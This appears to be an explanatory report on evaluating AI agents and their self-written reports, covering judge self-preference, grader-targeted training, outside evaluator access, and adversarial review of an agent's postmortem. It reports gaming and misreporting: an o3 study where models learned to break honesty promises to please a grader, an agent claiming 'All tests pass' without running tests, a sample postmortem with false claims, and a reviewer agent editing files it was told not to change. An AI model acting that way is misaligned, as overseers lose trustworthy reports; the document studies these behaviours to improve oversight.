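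Even when no model judges its own answers, a judge may prefer answers from its own family, meaning models from the same developer and series. Checking whether a Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than other models' answers isn't enough to show this bias, because Qwen's answers may be better. A model's preference for its own work can be deserved for the same reason.

*Who Judges Matters* demonstrates the problem using four model families. The judges were different sizes from the models that wrote the answers, so no judge saw its own answers. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total. By the obvious test, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 points and Yi showed no bias. Those results mostly tracked quality, with a correlation of 0.95 between a family's apparent bias and its overall strength in the comparisons.

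The researchers controlled for answer quality by having different judges evaluate the same answers. If the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than the other three judges do, the quality of those answers can't explain the difference.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
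| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi (01.AI) | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama (Meta) | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The Llama difference was calculated from unrounded figures. All four families showed the preference, including Yi. The obvious test had missed Yi's bias because Yi's answers were weaker. The average increase of 6.7 points could easily decide a close comparison between two products.

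The researchers also added human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons to their statistical model, and the preference did not shrink. This check is weaker evidence than the table, because the two people whose verdicts they used agreed on only two thirds of the cases they saw.

Familiarity may partly explain why the judges preferred answers from their own model family. They gave each word fragment in those answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with about 25% in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%, although the study can't show that familiarity caused the preference. The models were also fairly old, and the study included only four families.

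The order of the answers had a much larger effect than whether a judge shared a contestant's model family. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, so the researchers counted those pairs as ties. A company should also show judges every pair in both orders and avoid judges from either contestant's family.

### Why a training grader stops being a test

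Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be fixed code or another model. Using the same grader to evaluate the model after training can overstate how good the model has become, because training has selected for whatever that grader scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

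Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and a grader passes all of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it passes 40 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so it initially catches 95% of the errors. If training then makes the model produce only the kinds of answers that passed, in the same proportions, about 7% of its answers will be wrong (3 out of 43). The model has improved a lot, but the grader now passes every answer and catches none of the remaining errors. A different grader with the same 5% error rate, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, would catch nearly all of them.

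The same thing could happen to a forecasting model. If its training outcomes come from an AI settler that treats an empty search as a "no", the model could learn to predict what the settler will find instead of what will happen. Scoring the model with the same settler would then make it look more accurate than it is.

Besides repeating what was rewarded, a model might learn to work out what a grader will reward, which would threaten even tests that use a new grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers needed cases where the two differed.

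The researchers trained two copies of each saved version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model may treat such a claim in its instructions as false or as a sign of a test. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

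| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 tests on harmless matters of programming style, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

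The promise result comes from one task and one training run, and the released o3 had further training. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, so the difference between the two copies matters more than either copy's rate.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that a model may score well on safety evaluations because it recognises what the evaluator rewards. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user and the grader as a test and sided with the user. A developer should therefore keep at least one evaluator out of both training and the choice between trained versions. Repeatedly picking the version with the best score selects for the same mistakes as training does. Evidence from ordinary use also helps, because the model has less reason to expect a grader there.

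### Project ratings at the World Bank

People also learn to anticipate whoever grades them. When a World Bank project closes, the staff responsible write a completion report and rate the outcome. The Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the Bank's board instead of its management, reviews each report and gives its own rating. Its ratings are lower on average than the staff's, and people at the Bank call a difference between the two ratings a "disconnect".

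This group has its own incentives and can publish its verdicts, but its evidence is less independent. Most of its reviews are desk exercises that rely heavily on the project staff's records. A reviewer can notice when a report's conclusions go beyond its data, but would have trouble finding a failure that nobody wrote down.

The group's *Behind the Mirror* (2016) examined the Bank's self-evaluation and found that pressure over ratings can weaken learning. Staff tended to treat the reports as a compliance task and were less candid about failures. A manager who wants to avoid a disconnect has a reason to write whatever will survive review, which may not be what the next project's team most needs to know.

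A company can track the same gap for its agent. If the agent rates 80 of 100 jobs as successful and the reviewer accepts 65, the gap is 15 points. But a shrinking gap may mean either that the agent has become more accurate or that it has become better at predicting the reviewer. The company should occasionally have someone investigate a few jobs from scratch. It should also avoid rewarding the agent, or the team that runs it, for a small gap.

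### What AI companies let outsiders see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It argues that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors.

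The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms for METR come from METR and from IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its pilot, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms.

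| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected safety evaluations and records of earlier runs | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information, but it can't veto the report | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
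| Can the evaluator disclose how this affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, which removes the most direct financial incentive. However, OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and approves the staff who take part. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

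Anthropic's terms give much broader access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, and Mowshowitz argues that the first phase falls short of this. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can tell whether an evaluator that reports no problems was allowed to look for them.

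The bar on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because a company's newest and most capable models are often unreleased. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so somebody outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't. Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

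METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can add under such terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report that rated the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research as very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An evaluator who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed how poorly the report supported it.

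METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it published this disagreement even though Anthropic had the right to redact.

The redactions limited how far readers could check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore had a second opinion from people with different incentives, but they had to trust METR's reading of evidence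 that METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

Access alone doesn't make an evaluation useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Repeatable tests would also ease the problem of redaction, because a second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's results.

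### Matching the evaluator to the job

Most forecasts and postmortems don't justify an outside audit. A company can use cheap evaluators for claims that are easy to verify and reserve human reviewers for disputes, unclear wording and decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The evaluator should be able to open the run record instead of relying on the agent's summary.

| Evaluator | Suitable jobs | Main weakness | What to do before relying on it |
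|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Calculating scores, reading published figures, counting the pages an agent opened | A bug or a bad data source affects every case of the same kind | Run it on examples worked out by hand |
| Same model in a fresh session | A first search for faults that someone else can confirm | It has the same training, so it may miss the same errors | Test it on work the model has just produced, without naming the author |
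| Model from another family | Settling questions that need judgement, and a second review of a postmortem | Its errors may still overlap heavily with the agent's | Measure the correlation on 200 to 300 cases with known answers |
| Panel of models | Sorting cases into those that need a person and those that probably don't | All the judges may agree on a wrong answer | Compare it with its best member, and have a person recheck some unanimous verdicts |
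| Person | Disputed wording, split verdicts and explanations of why something failed | Slow, and open to hindsight and outcome bias | Withhold the outcome where possible, and ask for written reasons |
| Outside body | Public claims that the company would profit from, especially about safety | The company controls access and may redact the evidence | Publish the terms on access, payment, staffing and redaction |

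## Reviewing a self-written report adversarially

Someone who only reads a postmortem can judge whether it sounds plausible, but a false one can sound plausible too. In an adversarial review, a person or model has the task of finding what is false, missing or unsupported, and the company collects the evidence this takes. Suppose the agent that forecast the supplier's database release writes this postmortem:

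> I gave a 70% chance that the supplier would ship by 30 June, but it shipped on 9 July. Before forecasting, I checked the release page, the status page and the list of unresolved faults, and found no sign of a delay. The forecast failed because the supplier found a serious fault only in June. My forecasting script now checks the fault list, and its test passes.

The company can review it in nine steps.

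1. Freeze the report and the raw records.
2. Split the report into single claims.
3. Mark who wrote the evidence for each claim.
4. Compare the run record with a record that the agent's software did not write.
5. Rerun tests and calculations where possible.
6. Have a reviewer who doesn't know the author look for faults.
7. Let the author reply.
8. Have a third party decide the disputed points.
9. Publish the verdicts, with a list of what nobody checked.

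### Freezing the report and the records

The company copies the postmortem, the run record, the script and any saved web pages to storage that neither the agent nor the reviewers can edit, and hashes every file. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system for auditing private code that works this way. The system stops the audit if a file the reviewing model opens doesn't match the hash recorded at the start.

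If the author corrects the report during the review, the company should keep both versions and state which one the reviewer judged. METR did this for the Anthropic risk report whose conclusion it accepted in May. It published separate reviews of the version it first received and the updated version, and it recommends that readers use the first review.

Reviewers can change the material too. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an audit in which two coding agents reviewed the same folder. The instructions said to make no changes, but one agent edited three source files, and the other noticed that its recorded line counts no longer matched. Neither agent's findings from that period were reliable, since one had changed what the other was reading. Bhardwaj and colleagues now recommend giving each reviewer its own disposable copy and keeping it until the reviewer has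 finished. They also treat a reviewer's proposed fix as a finding to investigate, and don't install it.

The reviews themselves need raw records. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, checked the files from 900 review sessions before analysing them. In one set of 30, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced the findings, and so excluded the set.

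### Splitting the report and marking the evidence

A reviewer who judges a whole sentence at once may approve a false part along with a true one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which describes a method for checking agents' work, therefore allows only one claim per item of evidence, with a pointer to its place in the source. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) adds a field for whether the run record is enough to settle the claim or the reviewer has to check the delivered work. For example, a run record can show that the agent saved a script, but someone has to open the script to see what it contains.

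The company also notes who wrote each piece of evidence. A harness is the software that runs a model's tools and writes its run record. The postmortem contains seven claims.

| | Claim | What could settle it | Who wrote that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent gave a 70% chance | The timestamped list of forecasts | The company's program |
| 2 | The supplier shipped on 9 July | The download page | The supplier |
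| 3 | The agent checked three pages before forecasting | The run record and the company's log of web requests | The harness and a separate program |
| 4 | None of the pages pointed to a delay | Copies of the pages from before the forecast | The supplier, with copies from a web archive |
| 5 | The supplier found the fault only in June | The history of the fault list | The supplier |
| 6 | The late discovery made the forecast fail | New forecasts from the same evidence | New sessions run by the company |
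| 7 | The script now checks the fault list, and its test passes | The script and a new run of the test | An engineer's run |

Before anyone looks at the records, the company should decide how the claim will be judged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires an auditor to fix the exact claim, the period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records and the decision rule. The auditor then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The auditor narrows this to the claim that every such email sent with an attachment in March had a permission that a person had approved beforehand. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one.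 If that server's log is complete, this email is enough to contradict the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence covering every email the claim includes.

The same asymmetry applies to claim 3. A complete log without a visit to one of the pages is enough to contradict it.

Marking the writer helps because reviewers can easily mistake an agent's own words for evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding session that ended with the statement "All tests pass." The log shows that the agent had searched the test files but never run them. If the agent had also made this claim earlier in the session, a careless reviewer might have quoted it from the log as confirmation.

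### A record from a second writer

A run record is more detailed than a postmortem, but the harness writes it and can leave things out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) investigated whether someone who wasn't present during a run can check its record.

They first examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each one. A model from a second company reviewed the same frameworks and also found no checkable record.

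As with a sealed forecast, a hash can't show that the record is true. When the researchers made one harness write false records in 28 runs while computing a chain of hashes over them, the hashes verified in every run.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody has altered them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records from runs with GPT-5.5, though the records still looked complete. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

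Reading a record is still a good way to find out what went wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro read the records of 140 runs in which agents worked on faulty programs, and named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of them, respectively. With only the final code, none of the models named it in more than 17%. But when they had to quote the passages they relied on and label which ones rested on more than the agent's own words, they overstated the share that did. Claude overstated it by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted weren't in the material.

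The models and a panel of people then looked for alterations. They read 115 records that each contained one alteration, along with the 115 originals, without knowing which was which. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of all records are altered.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 52% |
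| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 29% |

Claude's result is the best of the four, but only about half of its flags would be right. If 100 of 1,000 records were altered, Claude would flag 49 of them and 45 (5%) of the 900 clean records, so 49 of its 94 flags would be right. It would also miss 51 altered records, which would make up 5.6% of the 906 it passed.

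Missing messages were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude answered "no" for 7 of 14 records that lacked a reply and for 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek answered "no" more often for the faithful records (11 of 14) than for those that lacked a reply (8 of 14).

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second record, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger. A program outside the harness logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process the harness starts and every file it changes. Code then compares the run record with the ledger to find missing entries, which appear only in the ledger, and invented entries or changed messages, which appear only in the run record.

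The strongest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It reported gaps in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those messages. Zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Even at that rate, if 10% of records were altered, about 75% of flagged records would actually be altered.

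An earlier test shows why researchers have to set the rules before reading the records. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. It flagged only one under exceptions they added after reading the records, but that figure alone would have been weak evidence.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the automatic comparison. When the models received the ledger only as extra reading, they named faults about as often as they did without it, and the researchers did not test whether it helped them find alterations. Whoever operates the computer could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, Dai and colleagues compared 708 logged model calls with the copies kept by the model's provider, and all matched exactly. The study's tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so longer runs may cause problems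 that its rules don't cover. Even when a ledger proves that an agent wrote a sentence, the sentence may be false.

In the supplier example, the company sends all the agent's internet traffic through a program that the harness can't edit. That program's log for 1 March shows visits to the release page and the status page. The first visit to the fault list came on 10 July, so claim 3 is false. An archived copy of the list from 26 February shows a fault marked as blocking the release. That contradicts claim 5, and claim 4 as it applies to the fault list.

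### Rerunning tests and forecasts

A new run can settle some claims without anyone having to trust the author or the record. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) builds this into the agent's software, which accepts "done" only after a check has run and passed. Over 1,050 runs each, Deng's system falsely reported success in 0.95%, compared with 8.10% and 25.05% for two systems without this rule. The rule can also leave correct work unaccepted. In a pilot with four small tasks, the system produced four correct results but accepted only two before the time limit, because the last checks hadn't run.

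The remaining false reports came from checks that didn't cover the whole task. In one development run, the goal was a file called hello.py, but the model had written its check for "hellopy.py", so the agent passed the check without completing the task.

A passing test is evidence only if it would fail when the work is wrong. After the audit with the two coding agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a test based on one reviewer's report still passed when they removed the repair it was supposed to test. They then removed twelve other repairs one at a time and reran the tests. Eleven of the removals made a test fail, but every test still passed after the other one.

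An engineer does the same for claim 7. The postmortem's test passes, but it also passes without the new line in the script, because it checks only that the script finishes. So the engineer runs the script directly and sees a request for the fault list in the web log, which shows that the script works.

The company can also test the explanation in claim 6 by giving ten new sessions the pages that the agent saw on 1 March, and another ten the same pages plus the archived fault list. No session has web access, and the model's training ended before July. The forecasts average 69% without the list and 46% with it. The unread list therefore explains the high forecast much better than a late discovery by the supplier does.

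### Testing the reviewer with planted defects

Next, the company gives the report, the claims and the records to a reviewer from outside the agent's model family, without naming the author. The reviewer must cite a location in the records for every fault it reports. It may miss some faults, and the company can estimate how many by planting some itself.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A reviewer may notice omissions more easily with a list of what a postmortem should contain, such as the evidence that the agent could have checked. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we don't know how many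 of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were right.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false positives as well as detected errors. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then had twelve systems review both the altered and the clean copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and the false positives were mainly objections to the mathematics. The choice of model had the largest effect on how many errors a system found. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

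Opening the sources helped where the models knew the subject less well. The researchers' own system, which has to fetch and read the papers a text cites, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while the other systems found at most 27%. In machine learning, it found 53%, but systems that weren't required to fetch anything found up to 60%. A supplier's fault list is probably much less familiar to a model than either field, so a reviewer of the postmortem should have to open the list.

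A company can use planted defects to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose it plants 20 in a set of old postmortems, and the reviewer finds 14 of them and 6 real ones. The reviewer's detection rate is 14/20, or 70%. If planted and real defects are equally hard to find, the number of real defects is

6 / 0.7 = 8.6

so two or three are probably still there. Twenty is a small sample, though. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with true detection rates from about 46% to 88%, which would put the number of real defects anywhere from about 7 to 13.

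The assumption that planted and real defects are equally hard to find is often wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review descriptions of electronic circuits. The models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same circuits. Mahmud suggests that an artificial fault usually changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistakes are in code that looks right throughout. If the company's reviewer finds 70% of the planted defects but only half of the real ones, finding 6 real defects implies a total of 12, not the 8.6 calculated from the 70% rate. Planting copies of faults that people found in earlier postmortems would make the planted defects more like real ones.

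The planted defects need checking too. Before the main analysis, Mahmud found that six supposedly faulty circuits worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the faults that the models seemed to miss. Planted defects also become less useful as tests over time. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their automatic checks, the checks accepted none of 209 defective pieces of work. When the team introduced a new kind of defect, the checks accepted 23.3% of the pieces that contained it.

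The company can also test the reviewer by attaching the wrong run record to a postmortem. A reviewer that still finds the postmortem well supported probably hasn't read the record. Rowstron ran a similar test by having the auditing system compare scientific papers with code from other projects.

### False alarms and excessive strictness

A reviewer told to find faults may also report faults that don't exist. In Mahmud's experiment, twelve models each judged 114 working circuits and 114 faulty ones, one at a time, with the specification for each. In total, they rejected working circuits 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits, but the share of working circuits each model rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

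When most of a report is true, a reviewer can easily reject more true claims than false ones. GPT-5.4 caught 96.5% of the faulty circuits but also rejected 29% of the working ones. If it reviewed a report with 10 false claims and 90 true ones at the same rates, it would reject about 10 false claims and 26 true ones.

Some rejections were based on requirements that weren't in the specification, and others on misapplied rules of the circuit language. A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The company should therefore check a reviewer's reasons as well as its verdicts. Circuit review is a specialised task, but *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models were also too strict with correct Java and Python code.

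It matters whether a model gives its reason or its verdict first. When Mahmud asked for the reason first and told the models to trace the circuit step by step, three weaker models improved by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer working circuits. The tracing instruction didn't help when the verdict still came first. In 15 answers, a model gave its verdict, worked through the circuit and then reached the opposite conclusion. A majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help either, because the model usually repeated its mistake.

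Asking a reviewer for more than a verdict can also make it stricter. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected more correct code when they had to justify their verdict and propose a fix. The paper suggests using the fix as a test by running both it and the original code and comparing the results. For a postmortem, the equivalent is to ask the reviewer for the corrected sentence and check it against the records.

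A reviewer's severity ratings are a weak guide to which findings deserve attention. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other developers rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but they gave the same ratings to 55% of the findings that matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults. Others were mistakes caused by gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, such as the claim that a real tool didn't exist.

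*HalluPeer* (2026) found that people also made things up in their reviews for a 2024 machine learning conference. Its detector raised false alarms when a reviewer was only quoting an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. A review should therefore clearly mark quotations from the report, or readers may blame the reviewer for the author's mistake.

The reviewer of the supplier postmortem finds that the agent didn't open the fault list before forecasting, and that the postmortem omits the supplier's record of missing 6 of its last 20 dates. It also objects that the agent should have phoned the supplier, and rates this fault critical.

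### When a critic or a debate helps

A company can have a critic attack the report and a judge decide, instead of relying on one reviewer. It can also let the author and the critic debate over several rounds. Each addition takes more resources, and experiments suggest that it is worthwhile only under certain conditions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In some runs the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the first model. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

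In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique, tending to summarise the objections instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company can easily test for both conditions on old reports. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less work.

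Critics are more useful for finding errors than for rewriting work. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had models look for planted errors in data tables. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding errors and avoiding false alarms. Adding a critic raised Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 from 0.19 to 0.47, but the amount of text processed grew sixfold. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to improve by nearly as much, but most of its solo answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read. With stricter formatting instructions, the critic's advantage almost disappeared.

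Adding a critic lowered the average quality of the models' plans for cleaning a data table by 1.6 to 15.5 points, because the writer accepted objections that the critic had invented. Quality fell for all four models, though none of the drops was statistically significant on its own. When the critic could run code on the table and the writer acted only on objections that cited the data, quality was 5.3 points higher than with a single model. Giving a single model the same tools to check itself didn't produce this gain.

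A second independent review is a simpler option. In Song's experiment, one review by the model that wrote the work and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% on nearly the same material, which is not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability as much as from combining different models. Asking for a second review in the session where the model wrote the work gave the worst score of the ten arrangements Song tested.

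None of these experiments used postmortems, but their results suggest trying one critic that can open the records and a judge instructed to check each objection before accepting it. The company can then use its planted defects to test whether this setup finds more defects than a single reviewer does.

### The author's reply and the final decision

The author should have a chance to answer each finding, because some are wrong and the author may know of evidence the reviewer missed. But a reviewer that sees the reply may give in too easily. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers became less accurate after reading the authors' replies, possibly because they deferred to the authors. The company should therefore save the original findings and let someone else decide which ones stand.

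The agent accepts that it left out the supplier's record. It disputes the first and third findings, saying that it already knew the fault list from an earlier session and that it had no phone. An engineer who took no part in the forecast or the review then checks the evidence for both claims. The engineer finds no earlier visit to the list in the web log or the run record, so the first finding stands. The agent's instructions and tools confirm that it couldn't make calls, so the engineer rejects the third finding, despite its "critical" rating.

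Some disagreements remain after a fair exchange. Anthropic published two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR, of its summer 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic said it largely agreed with the reviews, but the report's authors didn't endorse every concern, and more time might have settled some of the disagreements. Readers can weigh both sides because the company published the dispute instead of waiting for a consensus or editing the reviews.

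### Publishing what nobody checked

Readers can easily mistake a reviewed report for a fully checked one. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) recommends that a decision record state what it does not establish, and cites earlier work that lists both supported and unsupported claims. The final review of the postmortem could do the same.

| | Verdict | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported | Nothing further |
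| 2 | Supported | Nothing further |
| 3 | Contradicted, because the agent didn't open the fault list | Whether it read the other two pages in full |
| 4 | Supported for two pages, contradicted for the fault list | Whether the fault list changed between 26 February and 1 March |
| 5 | Contradicted, because the fault was on the list in February | Whether other faults also delayed the release |
| 6 | Contradicted, because the unread list explains the high forecast better | Whether the original session would have reacted to the list as the new ones did |
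| 7 | Supported by a new run, although the original test showed nothing | What the script does if the fault list is unavailable |

The company should also say which evidence outsiders can't see. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it tried to mark each place where its own conclusions depended on non-public material. METR could read the unredacted report, so it could also assess how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and how much the missing passages mattered.
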